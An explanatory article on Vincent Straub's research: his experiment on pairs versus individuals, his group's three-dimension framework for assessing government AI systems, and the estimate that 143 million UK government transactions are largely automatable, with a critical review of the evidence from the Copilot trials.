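# Vincent Straub on AI in government and the oversight of AI agents

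## Who is Vincent Straub, and what did his early research find about working together?

Vincent J. Straub is a social scientist and a doctoral researcher in population health at the University of Oxford. Between 2022 and 2024, he and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), published a group of papers on AI in government. They proposed a shared vocabulary for describing and judging the AI that public bodies use, in a field where social scientists and engineers had mostly developed their terms separately. They also estimated how many of the UK government's dealings with citizens could be automated with the help of AI. Before this, Straub worked on a laboratory experiment about whether two people do a job better than one.

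### Career and papers

Straub researched decision-making before he turned to government. An author note in the Journal of Information Warfare, *Vince J. Straub*, lists him as a research assistant at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet and society. His interests then included cybersecurity and the societal implications of AI. He had earlier worked for Nesta, the British innovation foundation formerly called the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts. He later joined the Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor and a co-author of two of the government papers, directed the programme until June 2025, according to Pearson in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*.

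Straub has left his Turing post, and most of his current work is about health. His Oxford Population Health profile, *Vincent Straub*, gives his doctoral subject as how genetics and life circumstances shape risky behaviour and health inequalities, and still lists AI governance among his topics. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's page, *Vincent Straub*, instead describes the doctorate as a study of Our Future Health, the UK's largest health research programme. In 2026 he and the demographer Melinda Mills published a software package for handling that programme's data inside the secure computing environments where researchers must analyse it. Straub told Oxford Population Health that people should attend to the "sociotechnical nature" of these environments, meaning the costs, habits and people around the technology. He takes the same view of AI in his government papers.

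His Oxford profile also mentions writing in *Nature*, *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, without giving the subjects. One of these pieces is a June 2025 letter to *The Guardian*, *A novel idea for men's emotional growth*, in which Straub urges men to read fiction. It is not about AI. His writing on AI in government is in co-authored papers, and the views in them belong to the group.

In *Artificial intelligence in government* (2022, revised 2023), Straub, Deborah Morgan, Jonathan Bright and Margetts reviewed the research literature and proposed three dimensions for judging a government AI system: operational fitness, epistemic alignment and normative divergence. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) sorts terms from different disciplines under three similar headings, for researchers and policymakers to use. In another paper, the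 group argues for "team-in-the-loop" oversight, in which a whole organisation is responsible for a high-stakes system. In the last of these papers, *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), Straub and seven colleagues estimated that UK central government carries out about 143 million complex, repetitive transactions with citizens each year. His co-authors were Youmna Hashem, Bright, Satyam Bhagwanani, Morgan, John Francis, Saba Esnaashari and Margetts.

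### Four terms

"AI system" is one of four terms that recur in this work. In the 2022 paper, Straub and colleagues use it for a data-driven, machine-based system that can complete a specific cognitive task with some autonomy and some ability to learn. The definition is deliberately broad and covers both a program that predicts whether an offender will reoffend and a drone that flies itself. These systems rely on data and can learn, unlike older government software, which followed rules written by a programmer.

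An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings with limited supervision. One example would be a program that reads a permit application, looks up the applicant's records and asks for a missing document. The 2022 paper uses the self-driving car as its example and doesn't define today's agents built on language models. It also uses "agent" for both people and machines, so when it compares a system with "other agents", those agents may well be civil servants.

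Generative AI produces new text, images, audio, video or code. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce language. The revised 2022 paper mentions one, OpenAI's GPT-4.

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to build, test or describe something. Standards bodies write many of them, and governments write others. The 2022 paper's list includes the professional association IEEE's engineering standard for the transparency of autonomous systems and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Standard.

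The same paper calls a government AI system a type of "human-machine network", because people carry out some of the steps between input and decision and machines carry out the rest. On that view, the system's performance depends partly on how well the people work together. The paper takes the phrase from a 2017 survey by Milena Tsvetkova, Taha Yasseri and others. Straub had earlier studied teamwork directly with Tsvetkova and Yasseri.

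### The experiment on working in pairs

Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri first released the study as a preprint in 2020, titled *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*. They published a revised version in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in 2023, titled *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks*. Tsvetkova and Yasseri designed and ran the experiment. Yasseri also designed the analysis, obtained the funding and supervised the project, while Straub analysed the data and drafted the paper.

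The researchers recruited 195 members of the public to use WildCam Gorongosa, a citizen-science website where volunteers label photographs from motion-triggered cameras in a Mozambican national park. Participants made five judgements about each photograph: whether it showed an animal, how many there were, what they were doing, whether any were young, and which species they belonged to. Identifying the species was hardest, with 52 options and no "I don't know" button. Participants weren't told during the session whether their answers were right. The researchers treated the combined judgements of at least 25 earlier volunteers per photograph as the correct answers.

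Everyone trained alone for 30 minutes. A random half (97 people) had targeted training, on pictures of eight kinds of antelope that are easy to confuse. The other 98 had general training, on more distinctive animals such as lions, baboons and warthogs. Everyone then took a 45-minute test in which all the pictures were of antelopes. For the test, 49 people worked alone, while the other 146 formed 73 pairs of strangers. Each pair had two members with general training, two with targeted training, or one of each. The pair shared a screen and had to agree on every answer, which one member then entered.

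The researchers scored performance in three ways. Pace is the number of images classified per minute. Accuracy is the share of classifications that are correct. Efficiency is the number of correct classifications per minute, or pace multiplied by accuracy. Someone who labels four images a minute and gets half of them right has an efficiency of two. Careful work that takes too long can therefore leave efficiency unchanged or lower it.

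The main results are changes from the first ten minutes of training to the last fifteen minutes of the test. For accuracy, a pair's baseline is the average of its two members' early scores. For pace and efficiency, it is the sum of their early rates, because two people working apart would have produced that much between them. If each member began at two images a minute, the pair's baseline is four. A pair that manages 3.6 images a minute therefore scores minus 0.4, even though it is faster than either member was alone.

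The changes in pace, from the preprint's supplement, were these:

| Group in the test | Number | Change in images per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General training, alone | 24 people | +0.97 |
| General training, pairs | 24 pairs | −0.41 |
| Targeted training, alone | 25 people | +1.65 |
| Targeted training, pairs | 23 pairs | +0.82 |
| Mixed pairs, against the generally trained member's early rate, doubled | 26 pairs | +0.01 |
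| Mixed pairs, against the other member's early rate, doubled | 26 pairs | +0.57 |

People working alone gained more speed than the comparable pairs in every case, and each gap was statistically significant at the 5% level. If anything, the table understates the advantage of working alone. Its baseline accounts for a pair using two people's time, but its gains compare one person working alone with two people working together. Two generally trained people working separately would have gained about 1.94 images a minute between them, while the pairs lost 0.41.

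Part of the loss may come from pairs sharing one computer, though. Straub and colleagues expected entering answers to slow pairs down a little at first, but they judged the effect negligible and did not adjust for it. That is a lot to assume when the baseline adds together the output of two people who each had their own computer.

This objection applies less to accuracy. On species identification, people with targeted training who worked alone improved by 41% on average, while pairs in which both members had that training improved by 24%. These are probably percentage points, because the paper computes change as a difference from the starting score. The p-value was 0.026, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 2.6% of the time if working in a pair made no difference. The preprint's main text gives 40% and a p-value of 0.003, which would be much stronger evidence of a difference,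 but its supplement and the journal version both give 41% and 0.026, so those figures are preferable.

Pairing did help in one case. Mixed pairs improved more in species accuracy than generally trained people working alone (p = 0.036) and pairs of generally trained people (p = 0.018). The journal article and the preprint's supplement differ on which gap was larger, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size. Mixed pairs were not more efficient than a generally trained person working alone (p = 0.557), because their slower speed offset their gain in accuracy.

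Collaboration may not explain even this improvement. One member of each mixed pair had just spent half an hour looking at antelopes, which were also the subject of the test, so the other member could have improved simply by deferring to them. People with targeted training who worked alone improved more than mixed pairs (41% against 29%), though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.134). On the four easier judgements, the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between individuals and pairs in the last part of the test.

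The published paper concludes that one expert is more efficient than two experts or a mixed pair, which goes further than its statistics support. A test on species identification in the preprint's supplement found no significant difference in efficiency between the three groups (p = 0.171), and the journal article itself describes the advantage as slight. The evidence that pairs are slower is much stronger than the evidence that one trained person gives more correct answers per minute than two.

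Straub and colleagues suggest several reasons why the pairs did badly, but they tested none of them. Confident people may have talked more accurate partners out of the right answer. Partners may have given each other's opinions equal weight even when one of them plainly knew more, a habit psychologists call equality bias. The time limit may also have cut discussion short and let the more dominant partner decide. The data offer some support for the idea that pairs needed time to get used to working together. In the first fifteen minutes of the test, pairs with targeted training slowed down without becoming less accurate, and pairs in general got faster as the session went on. The partners were strangers, and a session longer than 45 minutes might have narrowed the gap.

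The researchers advise managers to train people individually and let them work alone when speed matters. They recommend mixed teams when accuracy matters more and training everyone isn't possible. This is sensible for work that resembles the task, but they studied only one kind of image classification and no group larger than two. Their "experts" were people with 30 minutes of practice, and none of the 195 reported any real expertise in zoology. The journal version states that its p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons, so results around 0.03 are only suggestive. Nobody in the experiment worked with an AI system or checked the output of one, so the burden of coordination measured here may not apply to officials who do.

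## How do Straub and his colleagues propose to judge a government AI system?

Straub and his colleagues propose to judge a government AI system by how well it works, how well people understand it, and whether its behaviour is acceptable. They developed the idea in two overlapping papers, a short position paper on why researchers talk past each other and a longer journal article that turns the three criteria into scales.

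### The relational problem

The group presented *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* at the 2023 conference on AI, Ethics and Society. The paper describes a "relational problem" in research on AI in public institutions. Researchers from different fields use the same word for different things and rarely connect the ideas they study to ideas that matter in other fields.

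Fairness is their main example. In machine learning, it is often a formula, such as one that compares a program's results for different groups of people. Philosophers and lawyers may treat it as a question about justice that no formula settles. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a tutorial on 21 definitions of fairness. An engineer could therefore call a benefits system fair while a lawyer calls it unfair, and each could be right by their own definition.

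The group takes its evidence mostly from other people's surveys of research. Benjamin Laufer and others analysed four years of papers at FAccT, another leading conference on the social effects of AI, and found that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of wider AI policy. Abeba Birhane and others reviewed machine-learning papers and found that none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

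These surveys show that attention is lopsided, but they don't show that muddled vocabulary is the cause. Meg Young and others blame the influence of technology companies instead. Straub and colleagues accept that money and power affect which topics people study. They claim only that vocabulary partly explains why people study the same topic so differently. The claim is plausible, but they don't test it.

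Straub and his colleagues propose sorting concepts into three domains. The operational domain covers whether a system works, including its accuracy and reliability. The epistemic domain covers what people know about the system and how well they can understand it. The normative domain covers the rights and values that people expect the system to respect, such as fairness and welfare.

The framework has four levels: domain, scope, concept and method. An assessor starts with the domains, to check that no kind of question is missing. The scope describes what each domain covers. The assessor then picks the concepts that matter for the system and a method for measuring or protecting each one. A method can be a number, a technical standard or a procedure, such as having a person approve each decision.

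The group's worked example is a recommender on a government website, meaning software that suggests pages a visitor may want next. GOV.UK, the UK government's main website, has one. Using methods that the group mentions, an assessment might run like this:

| Domain | Scope | Concept | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | How the system performs its routine work | Accuracy | Percentage of correct predictions |
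| Epistemic | What people know about the system | Interpretability | A model card, which is a short report on a model and how it performs |
| Normative | Rights and values | Equality | A check against the country's laws on discrimination |

The group would also have the assessor ask whether the site works on old devices and whether the recommender relies on visitors' personal data. The right method depends on the stakes. A model card may be enough for a local council's website, but a national health service that used similar software to recommend medication might also need a person to check the results.

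This is useful as a checklist because an engineer who has measured only accuracy will see that two domains are still unassessed. It does less to resolve the ambiguity the group complains of, because they decline to define the terms or say which ones matter most. The engineer and the lawyer would both classify fairness as normative and still disagree about what it means. Some terms also fit more than one domain, such as accountability, which can be operational or normative depending on the definition. The paper ends with ten open questions, including how far it is acceptable to focus on one domain at the expense of the others.

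### The keyword study

For the 2022 preprint of the longer paper, Straub and his colleagues read through the literature and sorted 107 terms into the three domains by hand. For the version they published in *Government Information Quarterly* in November 2023, they ran a keyword study instead.

Straub and colleagues began with a literature search that yielded 99 articles. They drew 990 candidate keywords from these articles and reduced them to 69 concepts. They then built a network linking pairs of concepts that frequently occur together. The network has 64 concepts, which fall into five clusters, and 120 links, about 6% of the 2,016 possible.

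A network this sparse fits the group's complaint that the field is fragmented, but it is weak evidence of fragmentation. Many pairs of concepts have no reason to appear together, and judging whether 6% is low would require a similar figure for a field known to be well connected.

The study also missed fairness, as the group admits. This is awkward because they criticise an earlier typology by the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra for leaving out bias and fairness, and their own hand-sorted list from 2022 had included both. The more systematic method therefore missed the concept that best illustrates the relational problem, and the 69 concepts are not a complete inventory of what matters. This does limited damage to the rest of the paper, though, because the group had to use judgement to get from five clusters to three dimensions, and the normative dimension can include fairness even though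 the software missed it.

### The three dimensions

Operational fitness covers how far a system's make-up and functions match the published standards for operating in its setting, and how far it can be expected to outperform "other agents" at a specific cognitive task. A program that sorts benefit claims might therefore have to do so better than experienced caseworkers. People and machines are hard to compare fairly because they work under different limits. The group points to the psychologist Chaz Firestone's proposal for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for those differences.

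Epistemic alignment is how far the available information about a system meets published standards for sharing knowledge, and how far the people who build, run or use the system, and the citizens subject to it, know how it behaves. This dimension is meant to show whether claims about operational fitness are credible. If a supplier says a program is 95% accurate but publishes nothing about how it was tested, officials have little reason to rely on the figure.

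Normative divergence is how far a system's observed behaviour, including its consequences, departs from formal standards and from what affected parties find acceptable. It is meant to indicate whether the system is likely to last. A high score is bad here but good on the other two dimensions. The new name removes a contradiction in the 2022 version, which called this dimension "normative salience" and defined it as the degree to which behaviour aligns with standards, yet rated the systems that aligned best as "low".

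The 2022 version gives each dimension three levels and lists technical standards or similar documents that could help measure it. The table uses the later names for the dimensions and gives one example standard for each.

| Dimension | Bottom level | Middle level | Top level | Example of a standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational fitness | Basic: meets the critical benchmarks, especially for effectiveness | Intermediate: exceeds them, especially for effectiveness and safety | Advanced: meets or exceeds every benchmark, including reliability, usability and adaptability | ISO/IEC 4213, on how to assess programs that classify things |
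| Epistemic alignment | Nominal: information meets the critical benchmarks, especially for transparency, but knowledge is incomplete | Dispersed: information exceeds them, but some parties know more than others | Uniform: information meets or exceeds every benchmark, and all parties have complete and equal knowledge | UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard |
| Normative divergence | Low: behaviour consistently fits both formal standards and people's views | Moderate: behaviour consistently fits formal standards, but people's views vary | High: behaviour does not consistently fit formal standards | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Tool |

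The epistemic scale is the least workable of the three. The group compares the scale's top level with "perfect information" in economics, where everyone knows everything relevant at once. No real system will reach that level, because citizens would have to know as much about it as its engineers do. The scale also combines the quality of the information with how evenly people share it, so a system with mediocre documentation that everyone has read and understood has no obvious place on it.

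### Website links and autonomous weapons

Straub and colleagues use the three dimensions as the axes of a typology in which every government AI system should have a position. Their clearest contrast is between GOV.UK's related-links tool and lethal autonomous weapons, such as armed drones that search a city for enemy fighters and kill them.

Straub and his colleagues rate both the related-links tool and the weapons as advanced in operational fitness. Both may also rely on complex models, such as neural networks, that people find hard to understand. The tool is rated "dispersed" for knowledge and "low" for normative divergence, while the weapons are rated "nominal" for knowledge and "high" for normative divergence. The best argument for having more than one dimension is that the typology puts far apart two systems that a ranking based on technical performance alone would put side by side.

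The ratings are less well supported. The group drew on surveys of public attitudes where it could and otherwise relied on its own interpretation. An "advanced" rating is supposed to mean that a system meets every benchmark for effectiveness, safety, reliability, usability and adaptability, but the group gives no benchmark results for either system.

The weapons rating also fits poorly with the written scale. A system scores "high" only when its observed behaviour is inconsistent with formal standards, for example because it violates human rights. A drone that obeyed every applicable law could therefore score no worse than "moderate", even if most people found it abhorrent. Most readers would probably agree with the group that autonomous weapons belong at the contested end of the map, but they would be agreeing with its intuition rather than with a result of the scale.

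### Systems that don't work

The typology includes only systems with at least basic operational fitness. Straub and his colleagues assume that governments withdraw the rest. They cite a 2022 study by Joanna Redden and others, which examined automated systems that government departments had paused or cancelled and found that concerns about effectiveness contributed to half of those decisions.

That study can't support the assumption by itself, because it covers systems that departments stopped using and doesn't show how many ineffective ones stayed in service. New York City's MyCity chatbot was live when it wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, as Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. An official would want a framework to catch such a system, but this framework has no place for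 it. The omission is also odd because, in the 2022 version, the group criticises policy documents for assuming that AI systems work. Adding a level below "basic" would fix the problem.

### Weighing one dimension against another

The framework has no rule for trading one dimension against another. A tax office might, for example, have to choose between two programs that flag suspicious returns. One is simple enough for inspectors to follow. The other catches more errors, but nobody can fully explain its choices. The typology would describe this difference well, with the simple program ahead on epistemic alignment and the complex one on operational fitness, but it would not help the office choose between them.

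A fixed formula for judging these systems would probably be a mistake, since an unexplained suggestion matters less on a website than in a criminal court. The group says that normative divergence can often be judged only locally, and that no single type of system suits every task. One option is to ask the people affected. The group cites a survey study by Anne-Marie Nussberger and others, which found that the public values interpretability in AI but gives priority to accuracy.

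Minimum requirements would be easier to set than weights, and the group says its framework specifies the minimum conditions for government use. The only firm condition is basic operational fitness. If a system has high normative divergence, the group advises reassessing the other two dimensions and then, if the problem persists, making "other changes", which it does not specify. It never sets a level of divergence at which a government should stop using a system. This is the framework's most serious gap for an official who has to approve or reject a system.

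### The case for waiting for standards

Straub and his colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They describe the typology as mainly conceptual and its examples as illustrations. They chose three levels for simplicity and expect real grading schemes to differ, as the draft EU AI Act did with its four levels of risk. They also expect technical standards to make the dimensions measurable. For example, an assessor could combine scores for accuracy, robustness and usability into one rating for operational fitness.

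This answers the complaint about loose placements better than it answers the other complaints. A standard can specify how to measure a classifier's accuracy, but combining that score with one for usability still requires deciding how much weight to give each. Standards are also scarcest where people disagree most. The group's list for the normative dimension includes a survey of British attitudes to data and AI and a New Zealand charter. Both are useful, but neither measures a system as a test of classification accuracy does. The group concedes that this dimension is the hardest to standardise.

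Some of the rules have since become more definite. The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires impact assessments based on a system's possible effects on people's rights, according to Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025) in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares countries' AI policies, reports that governance is expanding but that the institutions and systems needed to carry it out remain underdeveloped. It also identifies a gap in how governments oversee their own use of AI, and argues that they should meet a higher standard than others because they exercise public power.

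*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns against mistaking standards and indicators for a complete picture of how well governance works in practice. A department could publish every document that a transparency standard requires and still leave citizens with no idea how it reached a decision. A score based only on standards would miss this problem. The definition of epistemic alignment allows for it by covering what people know as well as what a department publishes.

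### Later use

Later researchers have cited the framework more than they have used it. Engin and colleagues mention the journal paper as background, then build their own four-layer model of government technology. Rystrøm and colleagues cite it in passing and propose a different typology, based on technical design. Neither group rates a real system on the three dimensions, so neither has shown whether two assessors would give the same system the same rating, a test that would take little effort and be informative.

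In a short comment, *Unite the study of AI in government*, Straub and Bright (2025) repeat the complaint about disconnected vocabularies and again promote the three dimensions, now citing generative AI as the reason for urgency. They also say that a unified typology will need input from several disciplines and that the field still lacks an accepted one, so their own proposal had not yet won general acceptance.

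Something like normative divergence is still needed. AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* says the US federal government does not measure how the reasoning of the AI models it deploys compares with the public's, and calls for a body to do so. That body would have to decide whose views count and how much disagreement is too much, which Straub and colleagues leave to be settled case by case.

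## How much government work could AI help automate, and how was it measured?

In March 2024, Straub and colleagues estimated that the government carries out 143 million complex, repetitive transactions a year. They judged 84% of these, or about 120 million, to be highly automatable, meaning that at least three quarters of the tasks involved are routine. They didn't test whether an AI system could do those tasks, and they had no data on how long officials spend on them. The government has since run large trials of an AI assistant, but mostly for office work such as drafting and summarising, so the trials neither confirm nor refute the estimate.

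### Counting the transactions

The UK government publishes no official list of its services, so the group worked from a list that civil servants maintain informally. It found 377 services with a page on GOV.UK, run by 57 central departments, agencies and other bodies. The count excludes local councils, the police and the health service. A transaction is one recorded exchange of information, money, permission, goods or services between a user and a government body.

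Volumes were harder to find, because the government's public record of them stops in 2017. The group found figures for 118 services, mostly in that record. It estimated volumes for the other 259 with a statistical model, using each service's type and the number of visits to its web page. The model has an R² of 0.81, meaning it accounts for 81% of the variation in the data it was built on.

The total came to about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these come from one service, "Check if a vehicle is taxed", partly because number-plate cameras and car insurers run checks too. The median service handles about 44,000 a year.

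According to the group, errors in the model matter little because it supplies only 99 million of the 965 million. That is true of the total, but the model supplies more than a quarter of what is left when the vehicle check is excluded. The 143 million figure also excludes the vehicle check, and the paper doesn't say how much of it comes from the model, so the figure is probably less reliable than the total.

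The 143 million transactions belong to 201 decision-based services, in which officials must decide something, such as whether to issue a passport. Most of the remaining services only provide information, and the group treats those as automated already. It couldn't classify some of the others, and it couldn't access some without a government account.

The figure of 143 million surely understates the workload, because the group counted only transactions that start a service. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, it included about 444,000 new claims a year but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims. The group is confident that a full count across government would reach tens of billions, but concedes that it can't demonstrate this.

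### Scoring the tasks

The group borrowed a method from labour economics to judge how much of this work AI could automate. In 2003 the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers take over routine tasks most easily, because programmers can write explicit rules for them. Other economists have since scored occupations by their share of routine tasks. Straub designed the Automatability of Service Tasks (AST) index, which scores services in the same way.

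At least one author reviewed each service, reading its web page and guidance, following the steps an applicant would take, and inferring what officials would have to do in response. They then matched that work to a list of 193 standard tasks from an international classification of occupations. Services involved 7.1 tasks on average. The paper gives the maximum as 230, which must be a misprint. Filing information and checking its accuracy were among the most common tasks, and each appeared in more than 100 services.

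The index takes the number of routine tasks, subtracts the number of non-routine tasks and divides by the total:

AST = (routine − non-routine) ÷ all tasks

This gives a score between −1 and 1. Adding one and halving the result puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A service with eight tasks, six of them routine, scores (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5, which rescales to (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The rescaled score equals the share of tasks that are routine, in this case 6 ÷ 8. Following earlier research, the group used 0.75 as its threshold for "highly automatable".

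Of the 201 services, 149 (74%) reach the threshold, and 66 of those consist entirely of routine tasks. Only one service scores below 0.5. The better-known figure of 84% is a share of transactions, and it is higher because services above the threshold average about 800,000 transactions a year, compared with about 440,000 for the others.

Every service that the two driving agencies provide is above the threshold. Benefits, childcare and national security have the lowest average scores, and appealing against a visa or immigration decision is one of the least automatable services. Most people would expect this ordering, which makes the index slightly more credible.

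### One minute per transaction

The group's main claim is that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 1,200 working years annually. The arithmetic is sound, since 84% of 143 million transactions is about 120 million, and a minute saved on each adds up to 2 million hours. The paper assumes people work 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks a year, or about 1,690 hours, so 2 million hours is a little under 1,200 working years.

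Some summaries of the result are less careful. The paper's abstract applies the one-minute saving to every complex transaction, which would total about 1,400 years. In Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute*, co-author Jonathan Bright put the saving at "hundreds of thousands of hours", well below the paper's 2 million.

The minute saved per transaction is an assumption, since nobody timed these transactions with and without AI. The total is proportional to it, so assuming ten minutes would give 12,000 years and assuming ten seconds would give 200.

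Saving one minute per transaction is a small gain for an organisation the size of the civil service. The paper puts the civil service at about 500,000 people, of whom 55.7% work in service delivery. Spread over those 280,000 or so people, the 2 million hours saved is about seven hours a year each, or roughly two minutes per working day. The opportunity is therefore "huge", as the abstract calls it, only if AI saves much more than a minute per transaction.

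### What the index leaves out

The authors acknowledge that they couldn't measure how much of the work is already automated, which is the most serious gap. Departments are most likely to have computerised their routine tasks. If someone renews a licence online and an ordinary program checks the record, the transaction can score 1 even though no official spends time on it and AI would save nothing. Some of the 120 million transactions are probably like this, but the paper gives no way to tell how many.

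The index also gives every task equal weight, because the group had no data on how long each one takes. If the six routine tasks in the example above took a minute each and the two that need judgement took fifteen minutes each, the service would still score 0.75, but routine work would take up only six of its 36 minutes. Equal weighting could also understate the potential for automation, if the routine tasks are the slower ones.

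The authors relied almost entirely on desk research, without input from the officials who run the services. The steps an applicant sees are an imperfect guide to the work officials do. A form with five boxes might lead to one automatic check or to a week of letters. The list of tasks is also international rather than specific to the UK public sector, and researchers disagree about which tasks count as routine. The authors recommend that government repeat the exercise in more detail with those officials, which would fix most of these problems.

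Services also change quickly. When the group tried to match its list to the older records, it found many services that hadn't existed a few years before, including some created for Covid-19 or for leaving the European Union. Software built to handle one particular application might soon be obsolete. The group therefore advises automating procedures that many services share, such as checking documents.

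### The generative AI rating

The AST index treats non-routine tasks as hard to automate. Generative AI weakens that assumption, since a language model can draft a reply to an unusual query without anyone writing rules for it. Straub and Youmna Hashem therefore designed a second measure, which rates a service's potential for generative AI as none, low, medium or high. The rating depends on the tasks in a service, how staff organise the work and what tools they use.

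The group applied it to 20 services that scored below 0.75 on the AST index and rated 14 of them as having medium potential, including applications for benefits and visas. It rated only one as having high potential, a service landlords use to register for an exemption from energy-efficiency standards.

Straub and colleagues conclude that generative AI raises the potential for automation beyond what the share of routine tasks would suggest. This is plausible, but 20 ratings are too few to measure the size of the effect. They picked the 20 services from 52 below the threshold, choosing busy ones that the government had prioritised, so the sample may not represent the rest. Each service accounts for five percentage points, so changing three ratings from medium to low would cut the medium share from 70% to 55%.

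The rating also doesn't distinguish between AI that does a task and AI that helps someone do it. A service could have medium potential because a chatbot would help officials write clearer letters, even if no work were automated. The ratings date from early 2024, and a new assessment using current models might well produce higher ones.

### Freeing time without replacing officials

Later papers have cited the 143 million figure as a reason to use AI agents in government. The group itself argues, more modestly, that AI should take over repetitive steps so that officials have more time for work that needs judgement, creativity and discretion. It thinks very few occupations "can or should be entirely replaced by technology", especially in public services. In Futurescot's *Public acceptance paves way for the digital revolution*, Bright likewise described repetitive bureaucratic tasks as the big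 opportunity.

The method fits this position because it scores services, not jobs. A manager can't tell from a high score for passport applications whether the passport office needs fewer people. But the position also makes the benefit harder to see. The saving from cutting posts appears in a department's accounts, but if staff spend the time on harder cases instead, someone has to check that those cases are going faster or better. The paper suggests no way to do this.

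### What the Copilot trials found

The best evidence so far on time saved in UK government comes from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a large language model assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial, which ran from September to December 2024 and gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year.

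That figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered. They chose a range for how much time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group and could not establish how people used the time they saved.

The people who answered were also unusually keen users of Copilot. Only 2% had never used it, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, so the average across everyone with a licence was probably lower than 26 minutes.

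The Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and ran its own evaluation. According to Microsoft's usage data, the department's users averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the average user to save 26 minutes a day. Using Copilot to summarise a long report could save that much time, but using it for a typical email probably wouldn't.

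The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relies mainly on 300 diaries, in which staff recorded each task they did with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time spent on a task as lost if the person didn't use the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This strict and sensible rule reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. After the adjustment, drafting a document saved 1.3 hours and writing an email saved 0.2, while scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot.

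The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Times are in minutes and seconds, and accuracy is out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
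| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow or unskilled participant could change the result in any row, so the numbers are only suggestive. Still, the Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which people believed Copilot had saved them time on data analysis. A presentation that takes eight minutes less to make but contains mistakes may save no time once someone has corrected it.

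The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the analysts collected little data on it. Some people said they had spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the best design of the three because it compares 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. The analysts adjusted for differences such as grade, type of job, interest in AI and experience with it. They estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

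This figure and the 26 minutes from the larger trial probably measure different things. The department's estimates for single tasks include 26 minutes for finding information and 25 for writing emails, so the 19 minutes looks like an average per task, not a daily total. Across all eight tasks, that would add up to about two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. The comparison supports the claim that users save some time, but it doesn't establish how much.

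The comparison also has weaknesses, which the department acknowledges. Staff got licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often through a manager or a colleague's nomination, so users may have been more efficient to begin with. Nobody measured how long their tasks took before the trial, and all the times are self-reported.

The more important limitation of the 2024 estimate is that the department gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so the trial left out many of the people who deal with citizens directly. The larger trial included caseworkers, but they answered questions about Copilot in general, and the trial didn't measure how long their services took. Time saved on writing briefings is not evidence that benefit claims take less time to process.

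These trials may also understate what current tools can do. Microsoft added customisable assistants, which it calls agents, partway through the largest trial, and the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis.

### From minutes to savings

The government presented the 26 minutes as "a strong impact on time savings" in a June 2025 statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, questioned the figure in a letter to the head of the Cabinet Office, published as the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026). He called it "curiously specific" and asked how officials had calculated it. He also asked how the time saved would benefit the public sector, and whether that benefit would exceed the cost of licences, training and security.

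The published method explains the calculation. None of the three evaluations resolves the question about costs, and the Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a separate assessment.

Departments would struggle to answer that question even with better trials, because they often don't know what their existing processes cost. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (2025) describes departments' cost information as high-level and designed mainly to control overall spending. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, likewise found in *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* that departments often don't know what drives the cost of individual activities. The Turing group faced a similar gap and had to assume that every task takes the same time. Gareth Davies, who heads the watchdog, has called on departments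 to treat cost transparency as a prerequisite for productivity gains from AI, according to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026).

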